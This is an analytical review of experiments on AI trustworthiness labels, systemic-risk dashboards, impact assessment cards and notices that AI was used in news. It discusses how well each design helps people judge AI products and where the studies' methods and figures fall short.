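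Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested data security and privacy labels with 102 people. Participants rated their trust in hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants, and their anxiety about them, first without a label and then with one. The labels showed a low, intermediate or high level of protection, either as a traffic light or in words, and every participant saw both formats.

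Trust rose and anxiety fell as the level shown on the label went up. Text labels produced more trust and less anxiety than traffic lights, but people were willing to pay a larger premium for better protection when a traffic light showed it. Pfeuffer recommends text for raising trust and suggests companies may find the graphical labels more appealing. But both kinds of label showed the same levels, so the extra trust from text is an advantage only when the product deserves it.

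*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in a more realistic setting. In it, 100 people in Germany and Austria rated 16 invented products, shown in pictures with invented brand logos. Some products had a red, yellow or green traffic light, and others had no label. The traffic light now stood for all seven of the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI, which include technical robustness, privacy and fairness. Half of the products also had an advertising line.

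Better label colours raised participants' trust in a product, their acceptance of it, their intention to use it and the price they said they would pay. The advertising made no difference. The colours did not affect what participants thought of the brands, perhaps because they saw each brand with its label only once.

The evidence that the colours affected trust is overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 10²³¹ (the data are that many times more likely if the effect exists than if it doesn't). This is less impressive than it sounds, because participants had just learned what the colours meant. They also had little else to go on, since Pfeuffer paired products and labels at random. The result shows that people understood the traffic light, but it can't show that their judgement improved, because the invented fridges had no real level of trustworthiness to judge. Nobody bought anything, so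 the premiums were only what people said they would pay.

The same traffic light worked whether it stood for one criterion or seven, even though participants did not know how the seven were combined into one colour. Pfeuffer concludes that both kinds of label help people calibrate their trust. Another possible explanation is that people respond to a green light whatever it measures. If so, a green light based on weak criteria would raise trust just as much.

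### What buyers assume when there is no label

In both experiments, people rated unlabelled products about the same as products with an intermediate label. In the second experiment, their intention to use an unlabelled product averaged about 2.6 on a 1-to-7 scale, well below the midpoint of 4, so they weren't simply choosing the middle of the scale.

Pfeuffer says buyers are biased when they treat unlabelled products as yellow, and argues for compulsory labels. But if a third of products deserve each colour and the buyer knows nothing else, yellow is the sensible guess. It becomes a mistake when labels are voluntary, because makers of green products will display their labels and makers of red products will leave theirs off so that buyers assume yellow. Most unlabelled products would then be red, and buyers would trust them too much.

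*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more hopeful theory from economics: if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, all but the worst will reveal it. In practice, sellers publish favourable figures and hide the rest. The theory also requires buyers to be suspicious when a seller discloses nothing. Pfeuffer's participants were not suspicious of missing labels, though nothing in the experiments suggested that a missing label meant a seller had something to hide.

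A certificate that a product either has or lacks creates a similar problem. A product without one may have failed the test, or its maker may never have applied. Pfeuffer therefore prefers labels with several levels, but these remove the ambiguity only if every product has to carry one.

### A market full of lemons

Erlei and colleagues tested how labels affect choices that have consequences. In their simulated market, 330 people each judged ten photos of skin lesions, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews that might be fake. For each case, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, which they had to choose before seeing its answer. They then learned whether the decision was correct and earned 30 coins if it was.

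Good systems were right 90% of the time. The others, which economists call lemons because their defects are hidden, were right only 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The groups also differed in what they could find out by pointing at a system:

- No disclosure: only its name.
- Partial disclosure: an accuracy score of about 90% or about 65%. Every good system had the high score, but so did a third of the lemons.
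- Full disclosure: the accuracy score and a rating of the data behind the system, which together identified the good systems with certainty.

The high-scoring lemons represent products that do well in tests and badly in use. Partial disclosure can't expose them, so the value of the score depends on how common lemons are. If λ is the share of lemons, the chance that a system with a high score is good is

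(1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λ/3).

This gives 88% with three lemons, 67% with six and 25% with nine. The table's first two rows follow from the design, and the last two convert the published differences in earnings into correct decisions.

| | 3 lemons of 10 | 6 lemons of 10 | 9 lemons of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a system picked at random | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Accuracy of a system picked from those with a high score | 81% | 65% | 34% |
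| Cases handed to an AI (no and partial disclosure combined) | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Extra correct decisions in ten with partial disclosure | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Extra correct decisions in ten with full disclosure | – | – | 3.0 |

Partial disclosure significantly improved results with three or six lemons, but not with nine, by helping people avoid lemons when choosing a product. It did not significantly change how often they handed a case to an AI, and they became no better at deciding whether they needed one. People responded to the scores in much the same way whether they would have done better or worse alone.

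People who saw no disclosure learned surprisingly little from 30 rounds of feedback, which supports the case for labels. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

However, the lemons were unusually bad. They were right only 15% of the time on questions with two possible answers, where tossing a coin would have been right half the time. If they had been right 50% of the time, choosing a system with a high score in the market with three lemons would have raised accuracy by about 7 points instead of 13. Labels may therefore raise accuracy less in markets where poor products are merely mediocre.

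### Whether partial disclosure was enough

Partial disclosure did much worse than full disclosure in the only market where Erlei and colleagues tested both, which had nine lemons. Full disclosure added 91 coins per ten cases and partial disclosure added 8, a difference of almost three correct decisions in ten.

Erlei and colleagues stress that people with partial disclosure and three lemons earned about as much as people with full disclosure and nine. They take this as a reason to make disclosure easy to act on instead of complete. But the market with three lemons was far easier, so the comparison can't show that one score is as good as two.

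Full disclosure would probably have added less where lemons were rare. With three lemons, a high-scoring system was already right 81% of the time, so identifying a good one for certain could gain only 9 points on each case people handed over. With six lemons, the possible gain was 25 points. Buyers need the second figure most when many products look better than they are, though a single score may be enough when most products are sound.

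The paper also suggests that people used the scores less well as lemons became more common, but its figure for nine lemons is impossible. It reports that the share of lemons among people's choices was 55 percentage points above the optimum. Three of the four high-scoring systems were lemons, so someone who used the score perfectly would still have picked a lemon 75% of the time, and adding 55 points gives 130%. Erlei and colleagues may have used 30% as the optimum, which is the share of all systems that were high-scoring lemons. If so, people picked lemons about 85% of the time, only ten points more than necessary, and the main weakness was the score itself.

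Even full disclosure did not lead people to use the good systems as often as they should have. They almost always picked a good system when they used one, but handed over only 58% of cases. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the 30 cases, or about five correct decisions. That loss implies they were right on only about half of the cases they kept. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as reasons, but did not measure any of them. The group also had only 30 people.

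### What patients look for on a device label

A label can give more information than a grade and still show all of it at once. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels with 340 US patients. The patients imagined that a doctor had recommended a smartwatch app for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots.

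Every label stated the app's purpose and how to use it. The labels differed in eight other kinds of information, each with two versions. That allows 2⁸ = 256 different labels, too many to show anyone, so the researchers selected 32 and arranged them in 16 pairs. For each pair, patients said which app they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. This method, called a discrete-choice experiment, uses people's choices to estimate how much each kind of information matters to them.

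The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the chance that patients would choose a device.

| Change on the label | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High instead of low performance | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by a health care provider mentioned | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Advantage over usual care mentioned | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in, instead of unless they opt out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
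| Expert endorsement mentioned | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The preference for high performance is a good sign, because it moves patients towards the better device. The other results are harder to interpret. Four of the items compare good news with no information, and no label said that regulators had not approved the device, so the experiment can't show how patients would respond to bad news. The ranking of the items also depends on the versions the researchers chose, since a larger gap between high and low performance would probably have had a larger effect.

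Patients gave little weight to external validation, which means testing a device on patients from outside the group used to develop it. They may not have known why it matters, though it is the best protection against low-quality products with high scores, like those in the market experiment. A label could avoid the term by giving only the results of these tests, so that readers don't have to work out how far to discount the developer's own figures.

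In a second experiment, the same patients each rated four labels. They found the labels easy to read in 87% of ratings and easy to understand in 84%, but too mentally demanding in 27%. Patients in general would probably rate the labels less favourably, since 78% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Zhu and colleagues asked whether the labels were easy to understand but did not test participants' understanding.

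In the first experiment, high performance raised acceptance by 21 points among patients with higher health literacy but by only 8 points among those with lower health literacy. The figures that best show how well a device works may therefore be least useful to people who struggle with such labels. Mentioning a doctor's oversight had its strongest effect on people less familiar with AI and on those aged 55 or over. Oversight can be a real safeguard, but a maker could also mention it to reassure buyers of a device that performs badly.

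### Two apps with the same grade

Even an accurate grade loses information when it combines different qualities. With three levels for each of the Commission's seven criteria, a product can have any of 3⁷ = 2,187 profiles, and a traffic-light label reduces them to three colours.

Suppose two apps that check moles for melanoma have the following scores out of 100. Reliability is the percentage of melanomas the app detects, fairness is 100 minus the difference in that percentage between light and dark skin, and an auditor gives the privacy score.

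| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 87 | 80 |
| Fairness | 70 | 100 |
| Privacy | 83 | 60 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |

If two melanoma-detection apps get the same grade, buyers can't tell from it which app is better for their skin tone. For example, app A might catch 90% of melanomas on light skin and 60% on dark skin, while app B catches 80% on both. App A's overall figure would be 87% if nine in ten melanomas in the test were on light skin. With app A, a buyer with dark skin would face twice the risk of a missed melanoma (40% instead of 20%), while a buyer with light skin would face half the risk (10% instead of 20%).

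Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. If the lowest score decided the grade, app A would win by 70 to 60, which would mislead the buyer with dark skin. Giving fairness more weight would favour app B and mislead the buyer with light skin. An average also lets a maker whose app catches fewer melanomas make up the lost points by improving its privacy score, which may be much cheaper.

Three separate grades would be better, but a fairness score of 70 still doesn't show which group the app serves badly. The buyer with dark skin needs a sentence such as "Misses 4 in 10 melanomas on dark skin." A package can't fit every such sentence, which is the main argument for a grade that buyers can open to see the evidence. As with the hiring tool, though, the most serious weakness should be visible without opening anything.

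None of these experiments compared a combined grade with its separate parts. Researchers could ask people with different skin tones to choose between two apps like these, showing some people each app's combined grade and others its error rates for each skin tone. They could then count how many people in each condition chose the app that misses fewer melanomas on skin like theirs.

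## Risk cards and dashboards that open into evidence

A grade is less misleading when readers can open it and see the results it combines. Researchers have built several cards and dashboards that do this for the risks of whole AI systems. The intended readers include journalists, officials and members of the public, who often have to judge a system without using it.

### A dashboard for systemic risk

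The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread widely and affect public health, safety, basic rights or society as a whole. It doesn't specify which tests they should use. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, present a public dashboard that sorts existing tests under the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice:

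- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber-attacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The first layer is a table of nine companies, which users can switch to show 18 models. Each cell holds a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and one of fifteen grades from F− to A+. The published grades fit fifteen bands of equal width, so a score of 60 earns a B−. Readers who are used to B− meaning about 80% at school may think a model is safer than its score indicates.

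The scores come from 1,188 items in 19 public benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. These questions may have been in the models' training data, so Emmerson and colleagues count only answers to altered versions. Some versions change the wording or tone. Another places the same request in an invented job, with instructions and documents like those a model might be given in real use.

Clicking on a risk opens the benchmarks behind it, each with a one-sentence description and a link to its source. This second layer can change a reader's view considerably. For example, with worst-case scoring, Google's models got 60.9 for weapons, a B−. This is the average of 97.2 on direct requests to carry out chemical or biological harm, the highest score of the nine companies, and 24.6 on requests for help specific enough to be of practical use.

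The second layer also shows how little evidence supports some grades. Every grade for loss of control comes from a single benchmark, which asks models to choose between answers about power, resources and survival. These answers are weak evidence of how a model would behave. Based on the published scores, the four risks appear to count equally, so this benchmark determines a quarter of a company's overall score.

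Manipulation has the opposite problem, because its eleven tests measure very different things. One gives the model an unethical goal and asks it to persuade someone. Another asks it for approval ratings of political leaders. A reader who thinks the second test has little to do with manipulation can discount the grade, but only after opening the row and seeing the tests.

A one-sentence description of a benchmark is unlikely to reveal some of its weaknesses. Emmerson and colleagues asked a person to check 96 altered items against the originals, and 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, the figure was 67%, which is a good reason to trust the manipulation grades less than the others.

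### Settings that change the grade

Users can choose between average and worst-case scoring. The average includes a model's answers to all the altered versions of an item, while the worst case counts only its lowest-scoring answer. Worst-case scores were 15 to 37 points lower. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36, 50 and 49. Someone comparing only the averages would have missed how much more easily a change of wording or setting could get a harmful answer out of the Llama model.

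Part of the drop is automatic. A model that answers safely 90% of the time, whatever the wording, and fails at random has an average score of 90. But it answers all five versions of an item safely only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, so its worst-case score is 59. With ten versions, it would be 35. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same number of versions. They are still the better guide to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rephrasing the question.

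A slider controls how much a model's capability counts. Emmerson and colleagues combine the safety score s with a capability score c from an outside index:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

where w is the position of the slider. At w = 0, only the model's behaviour counts, and at w = 1, only its lack of capability does. Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 50, while a weak model has a safety score of 60 and a capability of 10. At w = 0 the strong model looks safer, by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5 the weak model leads by 73 to 63. They change places at about w = 0.33.

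The slider makes it clear that the grade depends on whether a capable model that usually refuses harmful requests is considered more dangerous than a weak one that refuses less often. With a single fixed grade, readers would not see that this judgement had been made. But adjustable grades can mislead people who see them second-hand, because a company could advertise the grade from its most favourable setting without disclosing the setting.

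### What 21 users understood

Emmerson and colleagues tested the dashboard with 21 people, recruited because they were easy to reach. Participants explored it freely and then rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. For some of these statements, the table shows how many participants gave a 4 or 5.

| Statement | Agreed, of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the average or the worst case | 17 |
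| I can easily find the source, method and limitations behind a score | 15 |
| The dashboard encourages me to examine other reasonable settings | 15 |
| I can tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show that an organisation is safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

Participants felt much surer of what the scores meant than of the scores' limits. This is worrying in a layered design, because people who understand the first layer may see no reason to open the next. However, someone who admits to not knowing a score's limits may use it more carefully than someone who claims to know them.

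The survey can't show which of these people would judge a model better. It recorded what participants thought they understood, but it had no questions with right answers and no comparison group. The published results also don't show how many participants opened a row of benchmarks or moved the slider. For a stronger test, researchers could show one group only the top grades and another the full dashboard, then ask both which of two models would be safer for a particular job. They could determine the right answer using results from tests that the dashboard doesn't include.

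### A short card and a long report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a simpler design, a one-page card that summarises an AI system. The team designed the card after focus groups with 12 people. It starts with the system's purpose and its risk level under the AI Act, then lists the system's benefits, its risks and ways to reduce them, the data it collects and the accuracy of its models. The card ends with certificates and contact details for reporting problems, and a QR code links to a full report.

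The experiment had 235 participants: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. They assessed two imaginary supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates. Each participant got the card for one system and a full report for the other. They then wrote an email of 50 to 250 words supporting or opposing the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system.

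Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. The times below cover both reading and writing.

| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with report | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Email quality with card | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Time with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
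| Usability with report, out of 100 | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability with card, out of 100 | 67 | 69 | 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The card helped participants write emails that were rated much higher, and in less time. The evidence on preferences is less decisive. Among the 65 developers, for example, the reported figure was 58%, but the true figure could be anywhere between about 46% and 70%. Some participants preferred the report because it was more thorough, even though people generally wrote worse emails with it.

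The ratings measured how well people argued. A top score required a clear recommendation and varied arguments on topics such as risks, data, benefits and ways to reduce the risks. These topics are also the card's main sections, so a writer who took one point from each would have done well. Developers made an average of 3.5 arguments per email with the card and 2.6 with the report. Making more arguments is useful in a public consultation, where a vague complaint is easy to dismiss. But the systems were imaginary and either recommendation was acceptable, so the experiment can't show whether the card led more people to the right one.

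The experiment also compared a short document with a long one, not staged disclosure with giving everything at once. In real use, the card could be the first stage, with its QR code leading to the report, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone opened the report from the card. Even the effect of length is uncertain, because the card also had plainer language, coloured charts and a different layout.

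A better test of the layers would put a serious fault in the report and only a hint of it on the card. One group would get the card alone, another the card with a working link, and a third both documents in full. The researchers could then count how many emails from each group mentioned the fault. If people with the link mentioned it no more often than people with the card alone, the second layer would not have improved their judgement.

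Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than long ones, but the short one also made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. As with the training-data summaries, lower trust isn't necessarily a fault.

### Counting who opens the report

None of the published results for the dashboard or the card include an opening rate. This rate is fairly easy to measure on a website, where the software can record what each visitor opens.

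Printed labels are harder to study. One developer in the focus groups suggested printing the card on the box of a smart speaker. Privacy or security labels on household devices can use the same two layers, with a short printed summary and a code that leads to the details. The maker can count scans of the code, but not the shoppers who looked at the box without scanning it. Dividing scans by sales would also be misleading, because some people scan the code only after buying the product, too late to help them choose. Researchers could instead watch a sample of shoppers, or run a trial shop in which they know who has seen the label.

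An opening rate also doesn't show which part of the layer people read. The average dashboard visitor might open one row of benchmarks, but it could be the row with the best grade. Opening the weapons row would not help someone comparing two companies' cyber grades.

### An atlas of facial recognition

Bogucka had earlier worked on a design with more stages. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024), in *Atlas of AI Risks*, began by asking 40 people in the US to write to regulators about uses of facial recognition, and then to advise on a tool that would explain its risks. Together, the 40 people came up with only 22 distinct uses, 18 risks and 8 benefits. Their advice led to six requirements. The tool should:

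- cover many uses
- balance risks against benefits
- sort the uses into categories
- reduce complexity
- suit people without technical knowledge
- make exploring enjoyable

One participant asked for "different depth levels", and the design included them. The researchers used a language model to produce a list of 138 uses with their risks and benefits, then had people check it. The Atlas shows each use as a dot. It opens with a five-part story that introduces the technology and sorts the dots by risk level, then lets users explore on their own. Pointing at a dot brings up a picture, a short description and the risk level. Clicking it opens a full profile with benefits, risks, ways to reduce the risks and the people affected.

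Users therefore see the risk level first, and see the benefits and specific risks only if they click. A user who only points at the dots learns that a use is high-risk without learning why. This fits poorly with the requirement for balance, since users must click to see the balancing material.

In the evaluation, 70 people used the Atlas and 70 used an ordinary dashboard modelled on an existing database of AI incidents. They wrote an email asking policymakers to stop some uses of facial recognition and approve others. Among Atlas users, 53% agreed that it had helped them understand both risks and benefits, compared with 32% of dashboard users. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 37 points. Participants also rated the Atlas as easier to use (68 out of 100, against 50) and better looking.

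These results favour the Atlas's design as a whole but can't show what the layers contributed, because the dashboard also did less to balance risks and benefits and had a less simple presentation. An Atlas with every profile already open would have been a closer comparison, although 138 open profiles would be a lot to read.

People also spent longer exploring the Atlas, which the researchers counted as a sign of engagement. In the card experiment, they counted less time as a sign of efficiency. Either interpretation can be reasonable, but time alone doesn't show whether people learned something or got lost.

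The evaluation could have measured whether participants changed their minds, but its published measures cover only ratings, time and comments. Participants had written a first email without any tool, so the researchers could have compared it with the second to see who had changed their position and whether their reasons had improved. In the comments, 20 people with strong existing opinions about facial recognition said the tool had not helped them, and 19 wanted more detail. The Atlas also counts the uses each person has explored, so its makers could probably report opening rates with little extra work.

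### Where a number came from and what to do about it

The designers of these tools decided what to put behind the first layer partly by asking people what they wanted. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, the study of AI estimates of privacy risk, shows in more detail what questions people have when they see a number. Its 44 participants, all Reddit users, each wrote endings for three comic strips about people who wanted to post anonymously, for a total of 132 stories.

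The estimate was the number of people a draft post could describe. A post that fits 20 people is riskier than one that fits 20,000. The strips showed the estimate in five ways: as a plain number, as a point on a meter, as a low, moderate or high risk, as separate risks from different kinds of people, or with the effect of each personal detail.

Several participants misread the numbers. One thought that an estimate of 100 people meant a 100% chance of being identified, and another took 100 to be the highest possible risk score. Others read an estimate of 20 people as a 1-in-20 chance of being identified. That would be right for a stranger guessing at random among the 20, but an abusive former partner knows far more and might pick out the writer immediately.

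In 17 stories, participants also raised doubts about how the tool had calculated the estimate. In 16, they worried about what it might have missed, such as the writer's style or earlier posts. An estimate that ignores earlier posts could be far too reassuring. A second layer could address these concerns by listing what the tool had checked and what it had not.

The other common question was what to do about a risk. In 41 stories, the estimate alerted the character to a risk but gave too little help in reducing it. Some characters cut so much from their posts that the replies were useless. In 25 stories, the character gave up on posting, deleted posts or left Reddit. The paper recommends offering users new wording that keeps the point of the post but makes the writer harder to identify.

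These were stories about fictional people, so the counts don't predict how often real users would stop posting. Participants had no significant preference among the five designs, although the plain number did worst. The stories are better evidence of what confuses people, since someone who misreads a number in a comic strip could easily do the same on a real screen.

The systemic-risk dashboard is much better for finding out why a model got its grade than for deciding what to do about it. An official who wonders why a model got a D for cyber-attacks can follow the grade to the benchmarks and their sources. But a hospital that already uses the model can't tell from the benchmarks whether to replace it, restrict what it can do or monitor it more closely. The Impact Assessment Card helps more with that decision, because it lists ways of reducing each risk and gives a contact for complaints,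 but many of those measures are for the company to take. A shopper who dislikes the face-recognition checkout mainly needs to know whether there is another way to pay, and that information belongs on the first layer.

### Layers for everyone and tiers for a few

Anyone can open the further layers of these designs. Some information about AI risks may be too dangerous to share so openly, such as a detailed account of how an AI could help someone attack a power grid. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate such risks. Participants supported sharing the main findings widely while keeping detailed scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies. Each reader's access would depend on their security clearance or legal duties.

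These restricted tiers keep detail from people who might misuse it, whereas progressive disclosure hides detail only until readers want it. Any member of the public can open every layer of the Atlas, for example. The same product could use both methods. Emmerson and colleagues let everyone inspect the benchmarks on their dashboard but keep the models' harmful answers off it.

The workshop produced a proposal but did not test it. Restricted tiers make it harder for the public to judge a risk, because a reader who distrusts a summary can't check it against the details and has to rely on the people who have seen them. Participants argued that an organisation should not both provide services to a developer and audit it. Keeping those roles separate would remove one reason to doubt the summary. The public layer could also name the bodies that have read the restricted material and state whether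 they agree with the summary.

Companies might also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Jackson and colleagues report a related worry, that developers may suppress a risk because disclosing it could expose them to lawsuits. Participants suggested legal protection for those who report risks in good faith. For the public layer, a useful rule would be to withhold a detail only if it would help someone cause harm. Under that rule, a company would withhold the steps of a cyber-attack but publish the share of melanomas that its app misses on dark skin.

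## Short and detailed notices that AI was used

Many people read news, look at pictures or reply to comments that AI helped to make. A publisher can tell them so with a notice such as "AI helped to write this article". The notice describes how the material was made but, unlike an error rate or a grade, doesn't show how reliable it is, so a careful newsroom and a careless one could print the same notice. These readers have no AI advice to follow or reject, so most studies measure their trust in the material instead of their reliance on an AI.

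### One line or a paragraph

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested how much detail a notice that AI was used should give. Forty people recruited around a research campus each read 12 short news articles in three sessions. ChatGPT had lightly edited some of the articles and written most of the text of the others. Nobody saw a notice in the first session. In the other two, one group saw a one-line notice above each article and the other saw a paragraph.

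For the articles that were mostly AI-written, the single line read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The paragraph listed what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

Participants rated each article for fairness, accuracy and lack of bias, with a maximum total of 15 points. They could also spend a token to see the article's source. After each session, they rated the fictional news outlet and said whether they would subscribe to it.

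| | No notice | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles, out of 15 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source participants checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that detailed notices lower trust and short ones do not, but their detailed notice lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. It did not affect trust in political articles, where trust matters more, or in the outlet. Even for lifestyle articles, the comparison with no notice is doubtful, because the p-value of .023 that the paper reports as corrected is what its test statistic gives without any correction for multiple comparisons.

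The session without notices also always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences between it and the sessions with notices. Participants believed their tokens were limited, so they may have saved them at the start. Eight said they had used one because they had reached the last article. The comparison between the line and the paragraph doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random. Going by the published percentages, people would have subscribed after 14 of 32 sessions with the line and 10 of 36 with the paragraph, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

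The notices also differed in content, so length may not be what mattered. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing just before publication, while the paragraph-long notice mentioned structuring the content, refining the language and suggesting fact checks. Readers of the longer notice could reasonably conclude that AI had played a larger part.

When participants saw both notices at the end, 22 of the 34 in the analysis preferred the paragraph and 11 preferred the line. Those who preferred the paragraph liked knowing which steps involved AI and saw the contact address as a sign of accountability. Of the 11 who preferred the line, eight suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail, which is a form of progressive disclosure that the experiment did not test.

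Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour short notices, partly because these maintain trust. Trust matters to publishers, but the study included no deliberately false articles, so it can't show which notice helped readers spot a problem.

### Chatbots and news pictures

A label's effect can also depend on what it is attached to. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed 60 high school students in Henan, China, six replies by AI accounts on social media and six news posts with AI-generated pictures. Half of the news posts were fake. One group saw no labels, a second saw simple labels and a third saw more detailed ones.

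The simple label on the replies read "AI social bots". In the detailed version, students could hover over that label to read that a large language model powered the account's automated responses. This added a second layer, but students could have guessed most of what it said. On the news posts, the simple label read "Image is AI-generated." The detailed label was a single longer text, with an added statement that the AI had learned from many images and a request to "carefully discern".

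| Compared with no label | Simple label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|
| AI replies | More trust in the AI account and more willingness to interact with it | No significant difference in either |
| News posts | Less trust in the content | Less intention to share |

The simple label therefore had opposite effects in the two settings. In interviews, students described the label as openness when it appeared on a reply and as a warning when it appeared on news. Both reactions are understandable, since someone chatting about courage or growing up may mainly want to know who is replying, while someone reading about a wildfire wants to know whether it happened.

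Hovering for more detail seems to have helped students little. Students with the detailed label trusted the platform less than students with the simple one. They looked at the text in the hover box, but the paper doesn't report how many opened it. It also reports that simple labels worked better for students who spent little time online, while explanations worked better for those who spent more. The study had only 54 valid questionnaires across three groups and tested many outcomes, so this difference needs confirmation before a platform tailors its labels to users.

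The most important result for judgement is that Chen and colleagues found no measurable effect of the news being true or false on students' trust or willingness to interact. Labels made students warier of posts with AI pictures, but the experiment provides no evidence that the labels helped them tell real news from fake.

### When lower trust is an improvement

Trust can fall because readers have become more careful or because they have started to doubt everything. Suppose a reader sees 100 posts, 80 true and 20 false, under each of two different notices.

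| | No notice | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts believed, of 80 | 72 | 56 | 70 |
| False posts believed, of 20 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Posts believed in all | 86 | 66 | 76 |
| Correct judgements | 78 | 66 | 84 |

Both notices lower trust, but A makes the reader's judgement worse and B makes it better. A questionnaire about trust in general would show a decline for both. To tell them apart, researchers need separate results for true and false material, just as they need separate results for correct and wrong advice.

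The notices tested in earlier research look more like notice A. Prajod and colleagues describe an experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. In another study they cite, readers had less trust in articles with an AI label, although they rated them as accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced this effect. Sources are a promising choice for a second layer because readers can use them to check a particular claim, but they can't tell which claim is wrong from a general description of the editing process.

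The increase in source-checking in the news experiment is encouraging for the same reason. But spending a token revealed only the original outlet's logo and headline, so participants weren't checking facts in any depth, and more of them gave interest in the topic as a reason (22) than trust (19). The result shows more curiosity about sources, which may or may not lead to better judgement.

Some people lose trust for reasons unrelated to accuracy. One participant saw no point in subscribing to an outlet that used AI for most of its work, since "I can just get the news myself". That is a sensible reason not to subscribe, even if every article is correct. A drop in subscriptions may therefore hurt the publisher even when readers have made no mistake.

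### Showing who did what

A notice can at least give readers an accurate idea of how people and AI shared the work. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, compared four ways of doing this with 32 people:

- Text: a short paragraph naming the AI model and describing its work and the journalist's.
- Role timeline: a row of person and robot icons, each with a caption describing one step.
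- Task timeline: five stages from story idea to publication, with details that appeared when the reader hovered over a stage.
- Chatbot: a menu of ready-made questions about how the article was produced.

Each participant saw all four designs with four versions of news articles, two written mainly by people and two mainly by AI. The disclosure appeared below the article. Participants then judged how much of the work AI had done and rated the design.

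About two thirds of their answers put the article in the right category, "primarily human-created" or "primarily AI-generated". Most of the others called it an even blend. But the timelines could skew people's judgement of how much humans and AI had contributed. With the role timeline, people thought AI had contributed more to the mainly human articles than with any other design. With the task timeline, they saw more human involvement in the mainly AI-written articles than with the text or the chatbot. The evidence for the second shift is weaker, because its published confidence intervals are compatible with no effect.

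The icons probably explain part of this. For an article whose text came entirely from ChatGPT, the role timeline showed five steps, and the journalist had three of them: the idea, the headline and the final review. All five steps were the same size, although writing an article is a much larger contribution than approving it. One participant said the design gave the impression that the roles were "half half".

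Kusters and colleagues call the text the least effective design, mainly because people rated it worst at showing the steps. Several people also found it dull, and one compared it to a legal disclaimer. But in the cases above, people judged the AI's share more accurately with the text than with the timelines, so it may be a better notice than its ratings suggest.

Participants rated the chatbot as the most informative design and the hardest to understand. It also took the longest, at 150 seconds per trial including the questionnaire, compared with 110 to 116 for the others. Yet the four designs did not differ significantly in how well people thought they showed who had contributed what, which was the main point of the notices.

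The task timeline was the most common first choice, but nine of the 32 participants overlooked its hover layer, even though they had seen the timeline four times in a quiet laboratory and had to answer questions about it. A larger share of readers would probably miss such a layer on a news site, where people are reading for other reasons. Some participants also disliked having to hover, and one suggested a small line of text to click instead. Phones have no mouse pointer, so they would need a visible button anyway.

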